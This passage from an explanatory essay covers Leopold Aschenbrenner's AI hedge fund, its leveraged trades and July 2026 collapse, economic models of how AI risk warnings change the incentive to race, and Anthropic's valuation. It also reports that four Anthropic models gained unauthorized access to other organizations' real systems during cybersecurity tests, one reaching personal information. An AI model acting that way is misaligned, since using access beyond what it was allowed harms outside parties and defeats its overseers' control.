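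The fund's early money came from Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, the investor Nat Friedman, and Friedman's partner Daniel Gross, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence in the month the essay came out. The four put in roughly $225 million, according to DaveManuel.com's *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026). The director of research was Carl Shulman, a forecaster with long-standing ties to AI safety who had once worked at Peter Thiel's hedge fund.

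Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, reports that someone asked Aschenbrenner why he was starting a hedge fund when a venture fund seemed the obvious choice. One of the fund's investors recalled him answering that AGI would affect the world economy so much that he could fully profit from it only in the most liquid markets, where people can trade large amounts quickly. His reasoning has some merit. A venture fund may wait ten years to sell its shares and can't easily bet against companies that AI might ruin. A hedge fund can make those bets and reverse its positions in an afternoon. It can also borrow far more easily, because its shares trade every day and can serve as collateral, and this borrowing became very important later.

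Promoting the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Aschenbrenner said that people who invested well could become very rich. Goldman quotes his suggestion that they could "maybe make 100x" if the market priced in AGI the next day.

He meant a sudden change in other investors' beliefs, which could happen before anyone built AGI. Even then, owning shares in the largest companies could not produce a hundredfold return. Nvidia was worth about $3 trillion that month, and a hundred times that is more than the value of all the shares in the world. Options could produce such a return. Suppose a share costs $100, and an investor pays $1 for a call option, the right to buy it later at $150. If the price jumps to $250, the option is worth $100. If the price never reaches $150, the investor loses the dollar.

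### How the claims became trades

Most of the fund's known positions correspond to a claim in the essay. The match is partly interpretation, since the filings don't include reasons for the positions.

| Claim in the essay | Examples of the fund's bets |
|---|---|
| Power will be the tightest constraint | Electricity companies Vistra and Constellation, gas producer EQT, fuel cell maker Bloom Energy |
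| Data center sites will be scarce | CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and bitcoin miners such as Core Scientific and IREN |
| Memory and other chip components will run short | Memory makers SanDisk and SK Hynix |
| AI will do office work | Bets against software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit |
| A few labs will build superintelligence | A private stake in Anthropic |

The fund also invested in bitcoin miners, which already have sites with large electricity supplies and can replace their machines with AI chips. In the essay, Aschenbrenner had wondered when technology companies would start buying aluminum smelters for their power contracts, and miners offered similar access to power. By October 2025 the fund owned 9.4% of the miner Core Scientific.

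Goldman (2026), in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, noted that the fund was betting mainly on electricity and computing capacity rather than on companies that build AI models. Those positions would gain from rapid construction, whatever the reason for it. Only the Anthropic stake depended much on who won the race to superintelligence.

Some of the fund's success had little to do with the essay. In early 2025 the fund held call options on about 20 million Intel shares. Intel's share price rose roughly 60% between the end of March and the end of the year, after the US government and Nvidia invested in the company. The essay mentions Intel only in passing, as one of several companies that connect chips to memory.

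### The complaint that caution became a sales pitch

Goldman reported in October 2025 that many AI safety researchers saw the essay as a betrayal. They felt that Aschenbrenner had turned their arguments for caution and regulation into a sales pitch to investors. One former OpenAI researcher told her that either Aschenbrenner no longer considered the existential risk a big deal or he was arguably being disingenuous.

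Another possibility is that an investor believes catastrophe could happen but invests for the futures in which it doesn't, as Thiel had recommended in 2008. The essay describes the control of superintelligence as an unsolved problem and says that failure could easily be catastrophic. Investing despite that belief would be consistent, though it wouldn't satisfy a critic who thinks the investing makes catastrophe more likely.

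Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and former roommate of Aschenbrenner's, defended the fund as a "theory of change", meaning a plan for influencing events. By investing, Aschenbrenner could show that he meant what he said and gain a credible voice in finance. The claim about conviction is easy to accept, since a spokesperson said that he had almost all of his net worth in the fund. (He also stood to earn fees on other people's money, which requires less conviction.)

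He also seems to have gained influence. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January 2025 and AI shares fell, an analyst at another large fund reportedly persuaded colleagues not to sell by telling them, "Leopold says it's fine." It is much less clear that Aschenbrenner used this influence to make AI safer. Tallinn had also invested partly to gain influence, and by 2023 he thought the strategy had failed.

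A former strategist in the effective altruism movement charged more specifically that a fund of this size was "meaningfully providing capital" to the AI race. The charge is weaker than it sounds for most of the fund's trades. When a fund buys existing shares in Core Scientific, for example, the money goes to the previous owners. The company benefits only indirectly, because a higher share price lets it raise money on better terms. The charge is stronger for Anthropic if the fund bought newly issued shares, because the cash would then have gone to a frontier lab.

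### Returns, and why the reported sizes differ

*On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) lists most of the returns in the next table. The 47% gain is from Goldman, and the last row is from Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. The right-hand column shows the value of $100 invested at the start of 2025.

| Period | Return | Value of $100 at the end |
|---|---|---|
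| First half of 2025 | +47% | $147 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | +33% | $196 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | +56% | $305 |
| First half of 2026 | +439% | $1,644 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | −65% | $575 |

The fund was still up 88.5% for the year through September 2026, despite one of the largest trading losses in history. Investors' returns depended almost entirely on when they joined. Someone who invested at the beginning of 2025 had nearly six times their original money, while someone who invested at the end of June 2026 had lost about two thirds of theirs within weeks.

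Varun also gives a return of 67% for the second quarter of 2025. If that figure and Goldman's are both right, the fund lost about 12% in the first quarter, when its reaction to DeepSeek was building Aschenbrenner's reputation on Wall Street.

The fund's size is harder to establish than its returns. It reported $5.5 billion of holdings for the end of 2025 in one filing and $9.3 billion of assets in another a few weeks later. The smaller figure came from a 13F, a quarterly list that large US investment managers must publish, which covers mainly shares listed in the United States and some options on them. It leaves out cash, private companies, most foreign shares and most short positions (bets that a share will fall). SK Hynix, which trades in South Korea, would not normally appear. The larger figure came from a form that counts all of a fund's assets, including those bought with borrowed money.

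Options distort the list further, because a 13F counts an option at the value of the shares it covers, not at what the fund paid for it. The fund's May 2026 filing showed $13.68 billion of holdings at the end of March, including $8.46 billion of put options, nearly all on chip makers and other AI hardware companies. A put is the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price falls. One analyst concluded that Aschenbrenner "may have just called the top".

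But if those puts cost 5% of the value of the shares, the fund had spent $423 million on them and could lose no more than that on the puts. DaveManuel.com describes the puts as insurance for a fund that still expected the AI boom to continue. If so, the insurance was small. If the fund had kept all the puts until July and every share had fallen 30% below the price at which the fund could sell it, the puts would have paid about $2.5 billion, far less than the fund lost that month.

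Klotter (2026) made the opposite mistake in November, reporting in *Nicht schon wieder* that the fund had lost 92% of its value in 2026 and had only nine positions left. The 13F list had shrunk mainly because the fund had sold most of its listed shares in July. Its investors were still ahead for the year at the end of September.

### The margin calls of July 2026

By the summer of 2026 the fund's capital had grown to well over $20 billion. It reportedly had about $10 billion left after losing 67% in July, which implies roughly $30 billion at the start of the month. Press reports put the peak at $45 billion, but some describe this as capital and others as assets, so it may include borrowed money. The widely quoted loss of $35 billion is therefore also uncertain, since a 67% loss on $30 billion would be about $20 billion.

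*The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the fund's collapse, drawing largely on the Wall Street Journal. Traders had become nervous about AI spending without clear returns, and shares in memory makers such as SK Hynix and SanDisk fell by about 30%. Chip shares had their worst month since 2002. The fund had borrowed heavily against its shares, and as they lost value, its banks made margin calls, demanding more collateral. Aschenbrenner sold shares to meet the calls, which pushed prices down further. Rivals who had worked out what he owned bet against the same shares, expecting that he would have to sell more. He later compared the collapse to a bank run.

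Aschenbrenner also tried to sell $3.5 billion of the fund's Anthropic shares to venture firms, but the deal fell through. His fiancée, Avital Balwit, was chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, and they were due to marry that weekend. Before the market opened on Thursday, July 30, Ken Griffin's firm Citadel bought most of the fund's listed shares at more than 10% below market value. Aschenbrenner used the money to pay off the fund's bank debt, which let it keep the Anthropic stake. He wrote to investors, "I take full responsibility for these events."

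Leverage, or investing with borrowed money, explains how the fund could lose so much so quickly. Hugh Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, reports leverage of up to 400%. If this means that a fund with $100 of its own capital borrows $300 and buys $400 of shares, a 17% fall would reduce the shares' value to $332. After repaying the $300, the fund would have $32 left, a loss of 68% of its capital. A 25% fall would leave it with nothing.

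| Assets as a multiple of capital | Fall in assets that costs 67% of capital | Fall that costs all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no borrowing) | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | 34% | 50% |
| 3 | 22% | 33% |
| 4 | 17% | 25% |
| 5 | 13% | 20% |

The last row is there because Roytburg describes the leverage differently, as three to four dollars borrowed for every dollar of capital, which would make assets four to five times capital.

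Falling prices also raise leverage without any new borrowing. After the 17% fall, the fund in the example has $332 of shares and $32 of capital, so its assets are more than ten times its capital. To get back to four times, it would have to sell about $204 of shares, over 60% of its remaining shares. If it has to sell at a discount, it loses more. At four times leverage, a fall of only 7.5% followed by a sale of everything at 10% below the market price would also cost 67% of the capital.

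If the fund owned mostly memory shares, it can't have been leveraged four times overall, because a 30% fall would have wiped it out. It presumably also held shares that fell less and made some gains on its short positions, and its Anthropic stake had no daily market price.

The episode also weakens Aschenbrenner's reason for choosing public markets. They are much less liquid for someone who has to sell billions of dollars of shares within days than for someone selling a few million, especially when other traders know about the forced sale.

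### What the losses can and can't test

Strong belief in a forecast can lead an investor to borrow too much. The Kelly criterion is a rule for choosing how much to bet so that money grows as fast as possible over the long run. For a portfolio of shares, the best leverage under this rule is roughly the expected annual return above the cost of borrowing, divided by the square of the volatility (the typical size of a year's swings). The Free Press said Aschenbrenner had gone "full Kelly", but it used the term to mean seeking the highest return without regard to risk.

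Suppose the volatility is 50%, so its square is 0.25. An investor who expects an intelligence explosion can easily conclude that shares will beat the cost of borrowing by 100 percentage points a year, in which case the best leverage is 1 ÷ 0.25, or four times. If the true advantage is 40 points, the best leverage is only 1.6 times. An investor who kept using four times would probably lose money in the long run, even though the shares were an excellent investment.

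July 2026 was therefore a fairly clean test of the fund's position sizes and borrowing, which it nearly failed. A fund that owned the same shares without debt would have had a terrible month, but no bank could have forced it to sell. Aschenbrenner seems to agree about the cause. He told investors he would put more emphasis on avoiding catastrophic losses, and he has said that "the market humbled us".

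The crash is very weak evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast of superintelligence by the end of the decade. Share prices fell because investors doubted that AI spending would pay off soon enough, which is compatible with AI research speeding up.

The earlier gains are also poor evidence *for* that forecast. Varun quotes Stephen Witt's New Yorker list of predictions that came true, including huge spending on AI infrastructure, trouble for traditional software companies and AI that outperforms people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. These support the early steps of Aschenbrenner's argument, but the fund could have made most of its money even if people still did the research, as long as ordinary customers wanted a lot of AI.

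His more recent views would make a better test. They appear in an investor letter that runs to 167 pages, two more than the original essay, according to Duprey (2026) in *Wall Street's AI Wunderkind Lost 67% in One Month*. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*, reports that he strongly favors Anthropic and expects Nvidia to lose its moat, its lasting protection from competitors. He presumably thinks AI will make it much easier to design rival chips or move software onto them, as Anthropic says its Mythos model did with AMD's chips in three days. His Nvidia forecast will have failed if customers keep buying its chips because switching is hard, however much the world spends on data centers.

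## How a warning can raise or lower the incentive to race

Aschenbrenner's critics thought he had turned a warning into a sales pitch. A warning can also attract investors when the person giving it wants to deter them. In *Information Hazards* (2011), Nick Bostrom defined an attention hazard as the risk created merely by drawing attention to a powerful idea, even one that is already public.

Bostrom reasoned that somebody who wants to do harm has many options and doesn't know which would work best. If a country talks constantly about defending itself against viral weapons, its enemies may conclude that viruses are worth investigating. A venture investor similarly has to choose among thousands of technologies. Around 2010 very few investors were looking at general AI, and an argument that it could transform or destroy the world drew their attention to it.

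Bostrom thought that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often make it seem more valuable, so keeping quiet isn't an obvious solution. He accepted that studying existential risks might do more harm than good, but hoped it would reduce them on balance.

A warning about an intelligence explosion combines two claims, that AI could become extremely powerful and that the result could be a disaster. Investors who believe AI will be powerful can buy shares, but almost the only way they can act on the danger is by not investing, which doesn't reduce it if somebody else buys the shares instead.

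### A contest for a prize

Economists often describe a race as a contest in which each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and nobody gets their money back. The best-known version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. If the prize is V, a lab chooses its spending to maximize:

Expected profit = V × (own spending ÷ total spending) − own spending

An extra dollar raises the lab's chance of winning by its rivals' combined spending divided by the square of total spending. The lab keeps spending until V times that increase equals one dollar. If n identical labs each spend x, this happens when V(n − 1)x/(nx)² = 1, so each spends (n − 1)V/n².

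If five labs compete for a $1 trillion prize, each spends $160 billion, for a total of $800 billion. Each expects a profit of $40 billion.

Now suppose a warning convinces investors that the prize is worth $3 trillion, but that a catastrophe will destroy it with probability q. The expected prize becomes 3(1 − q) trillion dollars, so spending rises as long as q is below two thirds.

| What investors believe | Expected prize | Spending per lab |
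|---|---|---|
| No warning | $1 trillion | $160 billion |
| Triple prize, q = 10% | $2.7 trillion | $432 billion |
| Triple prize, q = 25% | $2.25 trillion | $360 billion |
| Triple prize, q = 50% | $1.5 trillion | $240 billion |
| Triple prize, q = 80% | $0.6 trillion | $96 billion |

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In this example, investors who fully believed him would still more than double their spending.

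The result depends heavily on the assumed tripling. If a warning multiplies the believed prize by k, spending rises unless q is above 1 − 1/k. When k is 1.1, that threshold is only 9%. An investor who already expected a $3 trillion prize learns nothing new about AI's power, so k is 1 and any increase in the perceived danger reduces spending. On this model, warnings should have encouraged racing most when few investors had heard of general AI, and should encourage it less now that investors can see for themselves what AI can do.

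A warning can also bring in another competitor, as it did when Altman and Musk started OpenAI. In the model, a lone lab pursuing a $1 trillion prize would spend next to nothing, since it would win anyway. Two labs spend $500 billion between them, five spend $800 billion and six spend about $833 billion. The second entrant therefore adds about $500 billion to total spending, compared with about $33 billion for the sixth. The lone-lab result is unrealistic if taken literally, because real labs have to spend a lot just to build the AI.

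### Why harm to everyone can drop out

So far, the only loss a lab faces from a catastrophe is the prize, but its owners presumably also want to stay alive. Suppose they collectively value avoiding a catastrophe at $10 trillion and believe there is a 10% chance of one whatever they do. Their expected loss is $1 trillion whether they spend $432 billion or nothing, so even sincere fear of a catastrophe doesn't change how much they spend.

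The harm affects a lab's decision again once its owners think its own spending changes the risk. Suppose every extra $100 billion adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, and this adds $100 billion in expected harm to the owners. Each dollar of spending then costs them two. If all five labs reason this way, each spends about half as much, but they still ignore the harm to everyone else. If the harm to the whole world is a hundred times the harm to one lab's owners, and each lab had to count all of it, spending would fall to around 1% of its original level.

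But a lab that considers itself safer than its rivals may believe that its spending lowers the risk. If it thinks that every $100 billion takes half a percentage point off the chance of catastrophe, each dollar costs its owners only 50 cents, and if all the labs think so, they would spend twice as much. Altman reasoned roughly like this in 2015, when he wanted somebody other than Google to build general AI first, and Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier is similar. To people who reason this way, a more frightening warning is a reason to spend more. At most one of five labs can be safer than the other four, so the labs can't all be right.

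### Giving up caution to win

Tullock's contest deals with money, but racing also involves less caution. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled that part.

In the model, each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a losing team, where e is that team's enmity towards the winner. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

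If no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or complete safety where that comes to 1 or more. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
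|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, a successful project is always worth 1, so a warning can't encourage racing by raising the value of the prize, as it does in Tullock's contest. A warning can still encourage racing by increasing enmity between teams or by adding teams. The fear of Hassabis that led to the founding of OpenAI increased enmity and added a team.

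Information about capability also tends to increase the danger, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. When Anthropic published figures on how much of its research Claude could do, it informed the public but also gave competitors a better idea of how they compared. The table suggests that this sort of disclosure adds little danger when five teams are racing, since most of the increase comes from teams learning about their own capability.

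Every team in the model already understands the danger perfectly and cuts corners anyway, which seems to be the model's most important feature. Explaining the risk to them again would achieve nothing. Armstrong and colleagues instead suggest building trust between teams, merging them, or negotiating agreements to take more care.

### The claim that warnings are marketing

Some critics think the companies want people to be afraid. Lee Vinsel, a historian and sociologist of technology at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that can't do what their sellers promise, describes this as criticism that depends on hype about a technology and adds to it. The paper warns that lawmakers will regulate imaginary powers. For example, early drafts of the EU's rules on software marketed as able to read emotions concentrated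 on mass manipulation, until campaigners drew attention to the harm the software was actually doing.

Vinsel was criticizing critics, but the journalist Brian Merchant applied the argument to the sellers. In the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023), he asked why executives would keep telling the public how worried they were about their own product. He thought fear helped OpenAI by making people curious enough to try ChatGPT and making companies afraid of being left behind by competitors who used it. Merchant cited the historian David Noble, whose studies of factory automation in the 1970s and 1980s found that managers often bought machines because they feared being left behind, whether or not the machines were very useful.

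Merchant was writing about customers, but his argument extends to investors, who would like to own a company that other companies feel forced to buy from. *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024) later made a related argument about AGI, calling it central to AI companies' marketing.

The AI Now Institute, which published that report, applies the argument to people outside the companies too. It says that warnings of existential risk create a "Streisand effect", in which discouraging interest in something attracts more of it. This closely resembles Bostrom's attention hazard, except that Bostrom was discussing true information and the institute thinks the warnings are exaggerated. The institute adds that the warnings feed the idea of an arms race with China. It also notes that the US government spent $1 billion on an AI program in the 1980s, partly because it feared Japan would dominate the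 technology, and that the program failed.

Some critics accept that the people who gave the warnings were sincere. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argues that those who insisted AGI was near wanted to slow AI down but only accelerated it. He thinks they meant well but accepted hype too uncritically.

Other critics focus on how AI companies present danger. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who sees "unsubstantiated claims of power" that distract from environmental damage and exploited workers. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the practice "doom trolling" and says companies could build and promote useful products without it.

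Anthropic's Mythos Preview is probably the best example for these critics. The company gave the model to a small group of partners and withheld it from the public, saying that its hacking abilities made it too dangerous. State of Brand's *Anthropic's "AI Builds Itself" Story Lands Right on IPO Schedule* (2026) points out that the limited release made the model scarce, showed that Anthropic acted responsibly and advertised the model's power, while outsiders couldn't test the claims. It concludes that "dangerous and powerful is worth more than merely useful". Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* jokes about finishing the June 2026 essay with an urge to subscribe to Claude and ask what the shares would cost.

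It is harder to argue now than in 2023 that AI is much weaker than its sellers claim. But the marketing argument doesn't depend on sellers exaggerating, because accurate claims can also be marketing.

### Replies to the critics

Many people who give these warnings have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks (Fortune, 2026). Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes interviews with 20 people who study or campaign on AI safety, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They remained committed even though policymakers seemed to have stopped listening, which is hard to explain if their warnings were a sales technique. A few may gain donations, book sales or attention, but a well-known AI researcher who only wanted money could make far more at a frontier lab.

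The warnings are also older than the companies. Vinge wrote about loss of control in 1993, and Yudkowsky had changed his mind about rushing to build AI years before DeepMind existed. So marketing departments didn't invent the warnings, though they can still use them.

Another reply is that frightening people is a damaging way to advertise. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing frontier labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Axios reports that many people took this as either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing" ahead of the share sale.

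The State of AI argues that no bank selling a company's shares would want such a headline in the weeks before a roadshow, and that companies pay to suppress such messages. It suggests that a lab that deliberately hires people who worry about extinction will sometimes employ people who act on that worry.

That argument seems right about Hubinger, since a marketing department would be unlikely to approve "We have no plan." It is much less convincing about *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic edited and published as a company. Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low and that he worried about future systems capable of recursive self-improvement. A business customer could read that and keep using Claude, and an investor who ignored the danger would learn that Anthropic expected much more powerful products.

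So the critics explain some official company statements fairly well, but they explain the origin of the warnings poorly. The speaker's motive hardly matters to the race, however, because investors who come to believe in a bigger prize have a reason to spend more, whether a salesman or a campaigner convinced them.

### How warnings can reduce investment

Voters, regulators, judges and employees hear the warnings too, and each of these groups can make AI less profitable.

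Regulation could reduce the prize directly. In the example where the prize triples and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, each lab spends $432 billion. If investors also see a 50% chance that governments will ban or seize the winning system without compensation, spending drops to $216 billion, which is still more than before the warning. That chance would have to exceed 63% to cancel the warning's effect on spending. But if the warning raised the believed prize by only a fifth, a chance of about 7% would be enough. Fear of regulation should therefore deter people who already believed in the technology much more than people who have just discovered it.

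Some politicians have responded to the warnings, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for senators shortly after Coxon's post. Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes an Axios report that the company nevertheless had no plans to change its behavior.

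Anthropic has already lost government business, but its warnings weren't the main reason. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. By June the Department of War said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August over its designation as a security risk, but that an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. This is evidence that limits on how customers use a model can cost a company money, but only weak evidence that warnings can. The race as a whole may not have slowed at all, because the department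 planned to use other AI providers instead.

Liability is another possible deterrent. Someone suing a company for negligence usually has to show that it could have foreseen the harm, which is easier if its chief executive has publicly predicted that harm. The risk factors that help protect Anthropic from its shareholders might therefore help other people sue it. Lawsuits are most likely to influence a company when the harm is large enough to hurt it but small enough for it to pay for. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes a possible example, in which four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, and one of them reached an individual's personal information. Liability does little to deter companies from risking extinction, which the warnings are mostly about, because nobody would be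 left to sue.

One company's mistakes can also hurt other companies. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic treats a serious incident involving any frontier AI as a risk to its own business.

Public hostility can make AI more expensive to build. CNBC's sources, cited by Gizmodo, expected Anthropic's prospectus to list public antipathy to AI and data centers as a key risk. Warnings of extinction probably explain only part of this antipathy, since Americans were already unhappy about jobs, power bills and data centers before those warnings became widely known.

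In the contest model, raising every lab's computing costs slows AI progress without reducing investment. If local opposition makes computing 25% more expensive, each lab still spends $160 billion to compete for a $1 trillion prize, but gets a fifth less computing for it. Spending figures alone would therefore not show the opposition's effect.

Employees can refuse to take part in the race. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril. Leike's post drew about 6 million views and Sharma's about 1 million, compared with more than 100 million for Coxon's. If enough researchers left every lab, progress would become more expensive for all of them, but researchers who leave only the most conscientious lab mainly help its competitors.

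Warnings also help labs recruit. Anthropic's founders tell prospective shareholders that they started the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. This message appeals to people who might otherwise refuse to work on AI. Leike joined Anthropic soon after leaving OpenAI. The week Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board. He expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence unless alignment improves. He may well do more good on the board than outside it, but his decision to join doesn't make OpenAI less attractive to investors.

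### Who gives the warning

An outsider such as Hinton is fairly credible when he warns of danger, because he gains little if people believe him. His warning can still raise investors' estimate of how much winning the race would be worth, but it doesn't help them predict which company will win.

A company knows more than outsiders about what its unreleased models can do, and it benefits if investors think the models are powerful. Investors should therefore discount its claims about how powerful they are and give more weight to admissions that could reduce its sales. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its success depends heavily on developing the best frontier models, and that their capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures. The admission is useful because it describes a conflict the company would rather not have.

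A seller that asks for limits on itself can benefit from them if its rivals accept the same limits. Suppose all five labs in the original contest agreed to halve their spending to $80 billion. Each would still have a one in five chance of winning $1 trillion, and its expected profit would rise from $40 billion to $120 billion. Shareholders should welcome such an agreement even if they don't believe in catastrophe. So Anthropic's conditional offer to pause is compatible with both a sincere fear of disaster and ordinary self-interest.

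Verification matters because each lab would be tempted to cheat. If the other four kept to $80 billion, the fifth would do best by spending about $246 billion, which would raise its chance of winning to 43% and its expected profit to $189 billion.

Rules that keep competitors out can be profitable too. If an expensive licensing system reduced the field from five labs to three, each remaining lab would expect to make $111 billion instead of $40 billion. A company that asks for such a system might be right that it would make AI safer, but investors have no reason to see the request as a sacrifice.

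A lab that halves its spending while the other four carry on as before reduces its chance of winning from 20% to 11% and its expected profit from $40 billion to $31 billion. The promise that Anthropic dropped from its safety policy in February 2026 also limited only the lab that made it. Keeping such a promise when it was expensive would be good evidence of a company's sincerity. It would be much less effective at slowing the race, because total spending in this example falls only from $800 billion to $720 billion.

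## Evidence on whether warnings raised investment

In the contest model, a warning can raise or lower spending, depending on what investors already believed about AI. The evidence on which effect occurred is indirect, because nobody can observe a world in which Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom never wrote about an intelligence explosion. It comes from what investors said, what they paid, how markets reacted to news, and what else was drawing money into AI at the time.

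### The reasons investors gave

Investors often explain a purchase in a blog post, an interview or a letter. The table lists some of the clearest explanations.

| Investor | Investment | Main reason given | Danger part of the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | DeepMind, later Anthropic | To argue for caution from inside | Yes |
| Elon Musk | DeepMind | To keep an eye on AI | Yes |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | His own hedge fund | AI will automate AI research | Partly |
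| GV | Recursive | AI can close the self-improvement loop | No |
| Masayoshi Son | OpenAI | Superintelligence | No |
| Founders Fund | DeepMind | A cheap bet that others had overlooked | No |
| Amplify Partners | Recursive | The founders' records | No |
| Four investors in the Series H | Anthropic | Customers, culture and commercial momentum | No |

Only Tallinn and Musk said they had invested because AI was dangerous. Aschenbrenner wrote at length about the danger, but according to Fortune (2026), his message to people who moved early was that they had a chance at "the biggest economic windfall of the century". GV says that Recursive's systems will "safely improve their own capabilities" and praises the founders' commitment to safety, but doesn't mention any danger. None of the reasons in the table refers to *AI 2027*, a widely read intelligence explosion scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and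 others published in April 2025.

The worried investors also supplied much less money. Tallinn and Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's first two rounds, which raised a combined $704 million, about 1% of the $65 billion Anthropic raised in May 2026. But early money can matter far out of proportion to its size, because a lab that can't raise its first $100 million won't reach the later, larger rounds.

Sorting investors by their stated reasons probably understates the influence of warnings, because an argument can reach investors with its warning left out. IREI, a publisher for institutional investors, presented Aschenbrenner's "central argument in a nutshell", which was that AI could do the work of AI researchers by around 2027 and would then begin to improve itself. The summary omits his view that a failure to control superintelligence could easily be catastrophic. Someone who bought chip shares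 after reading it would honestly give self-improvement as the reason, and might not know that the argument came from a former safety researcher.

The sorting could also overstate the warnings' influence, because wanting to protect humanity is a more flattering reason to give for buying shares than wanting to get rich.

*Narrative power in the AI era*, a late 2025 essay from the venture firm Foundation Capital, contains the most direct claim by an investor that a story about superintelligence attracts money. It describes a loop in which "bigger stories unlock bigger checks", the money buys better AI, and the better AI makes the next story believable. According to the essay, superintelligence is a more useful fundraising goal than AGI because it has no upper limit and so can justify spending indefinitely.

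This supports the idea that investors respond to how much they could gain, but the essay's explanation doesn't involve danger. The essay also doesn't compare companies that told big stories with companies that didn't, and start-ups that left self-improvement out of their pitch have raised similar sums. A year earlier, its author had been negative about OpenAI, expecting it to lose its technical lead. The author still thinks that was partly right, but admits underestimating OpenAI's products and brand. The brand came partly from the company's story, but hundreds of millions of people were also using ChatGPT.

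### Anthropic's price and its sales

If warnings made investors value the self-improvement scenario more highly, they should have paid more for each dollar of sales. Anthropic is a good company to examine because it has warned about AI more persistently than any large competitor and its prospectus made its revenue public.

The revenue figures below for 2023 to 2025 come from *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a ChatGPT-written analysis of the filing. It also gives revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026, which matches the $16.3 billion that Nolan reported. The quarterly figures that Sacra, which researches private companies, takes from the filing add up to the same total.

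| Period | Revenue | Valuation, and when investors agreed to it | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $18.4 billion, early 2024 | 449 |
| 2024 | $386 million | $61.5 billion, March 2025 | 159 |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | $380 billion, February 2026 | 83 |
| First half of 2026, doubled | $32.6 billion | $965 billion, May 2026 | 30 |
| Year to September 2026 | $35.3 billion | About $1.5 trillion, November 2026 | 43 |

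The last row adds the final quarter of 2025 to the first nine months of 2026. Doubling sales from the first half of 2026 makes the May price look a little cheap, because that half includes June's sales, which buyers in May could only guess at.

Run-rate revenue better shows what each group of buyers could see. Most of the run rates in the next table are from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The August 2025 figure is Anthropic's own, and the last is Sacra's estimate.

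| Price agreed | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation ÷ run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | $18.4 billion | $87 million (January 2024) | 211 |
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $1 billion (December 2024) | 62 |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $5 billion (August 2025) | 37 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November 2026 | About $1.5 trillion | $80 billion (October 2026) | 19 |

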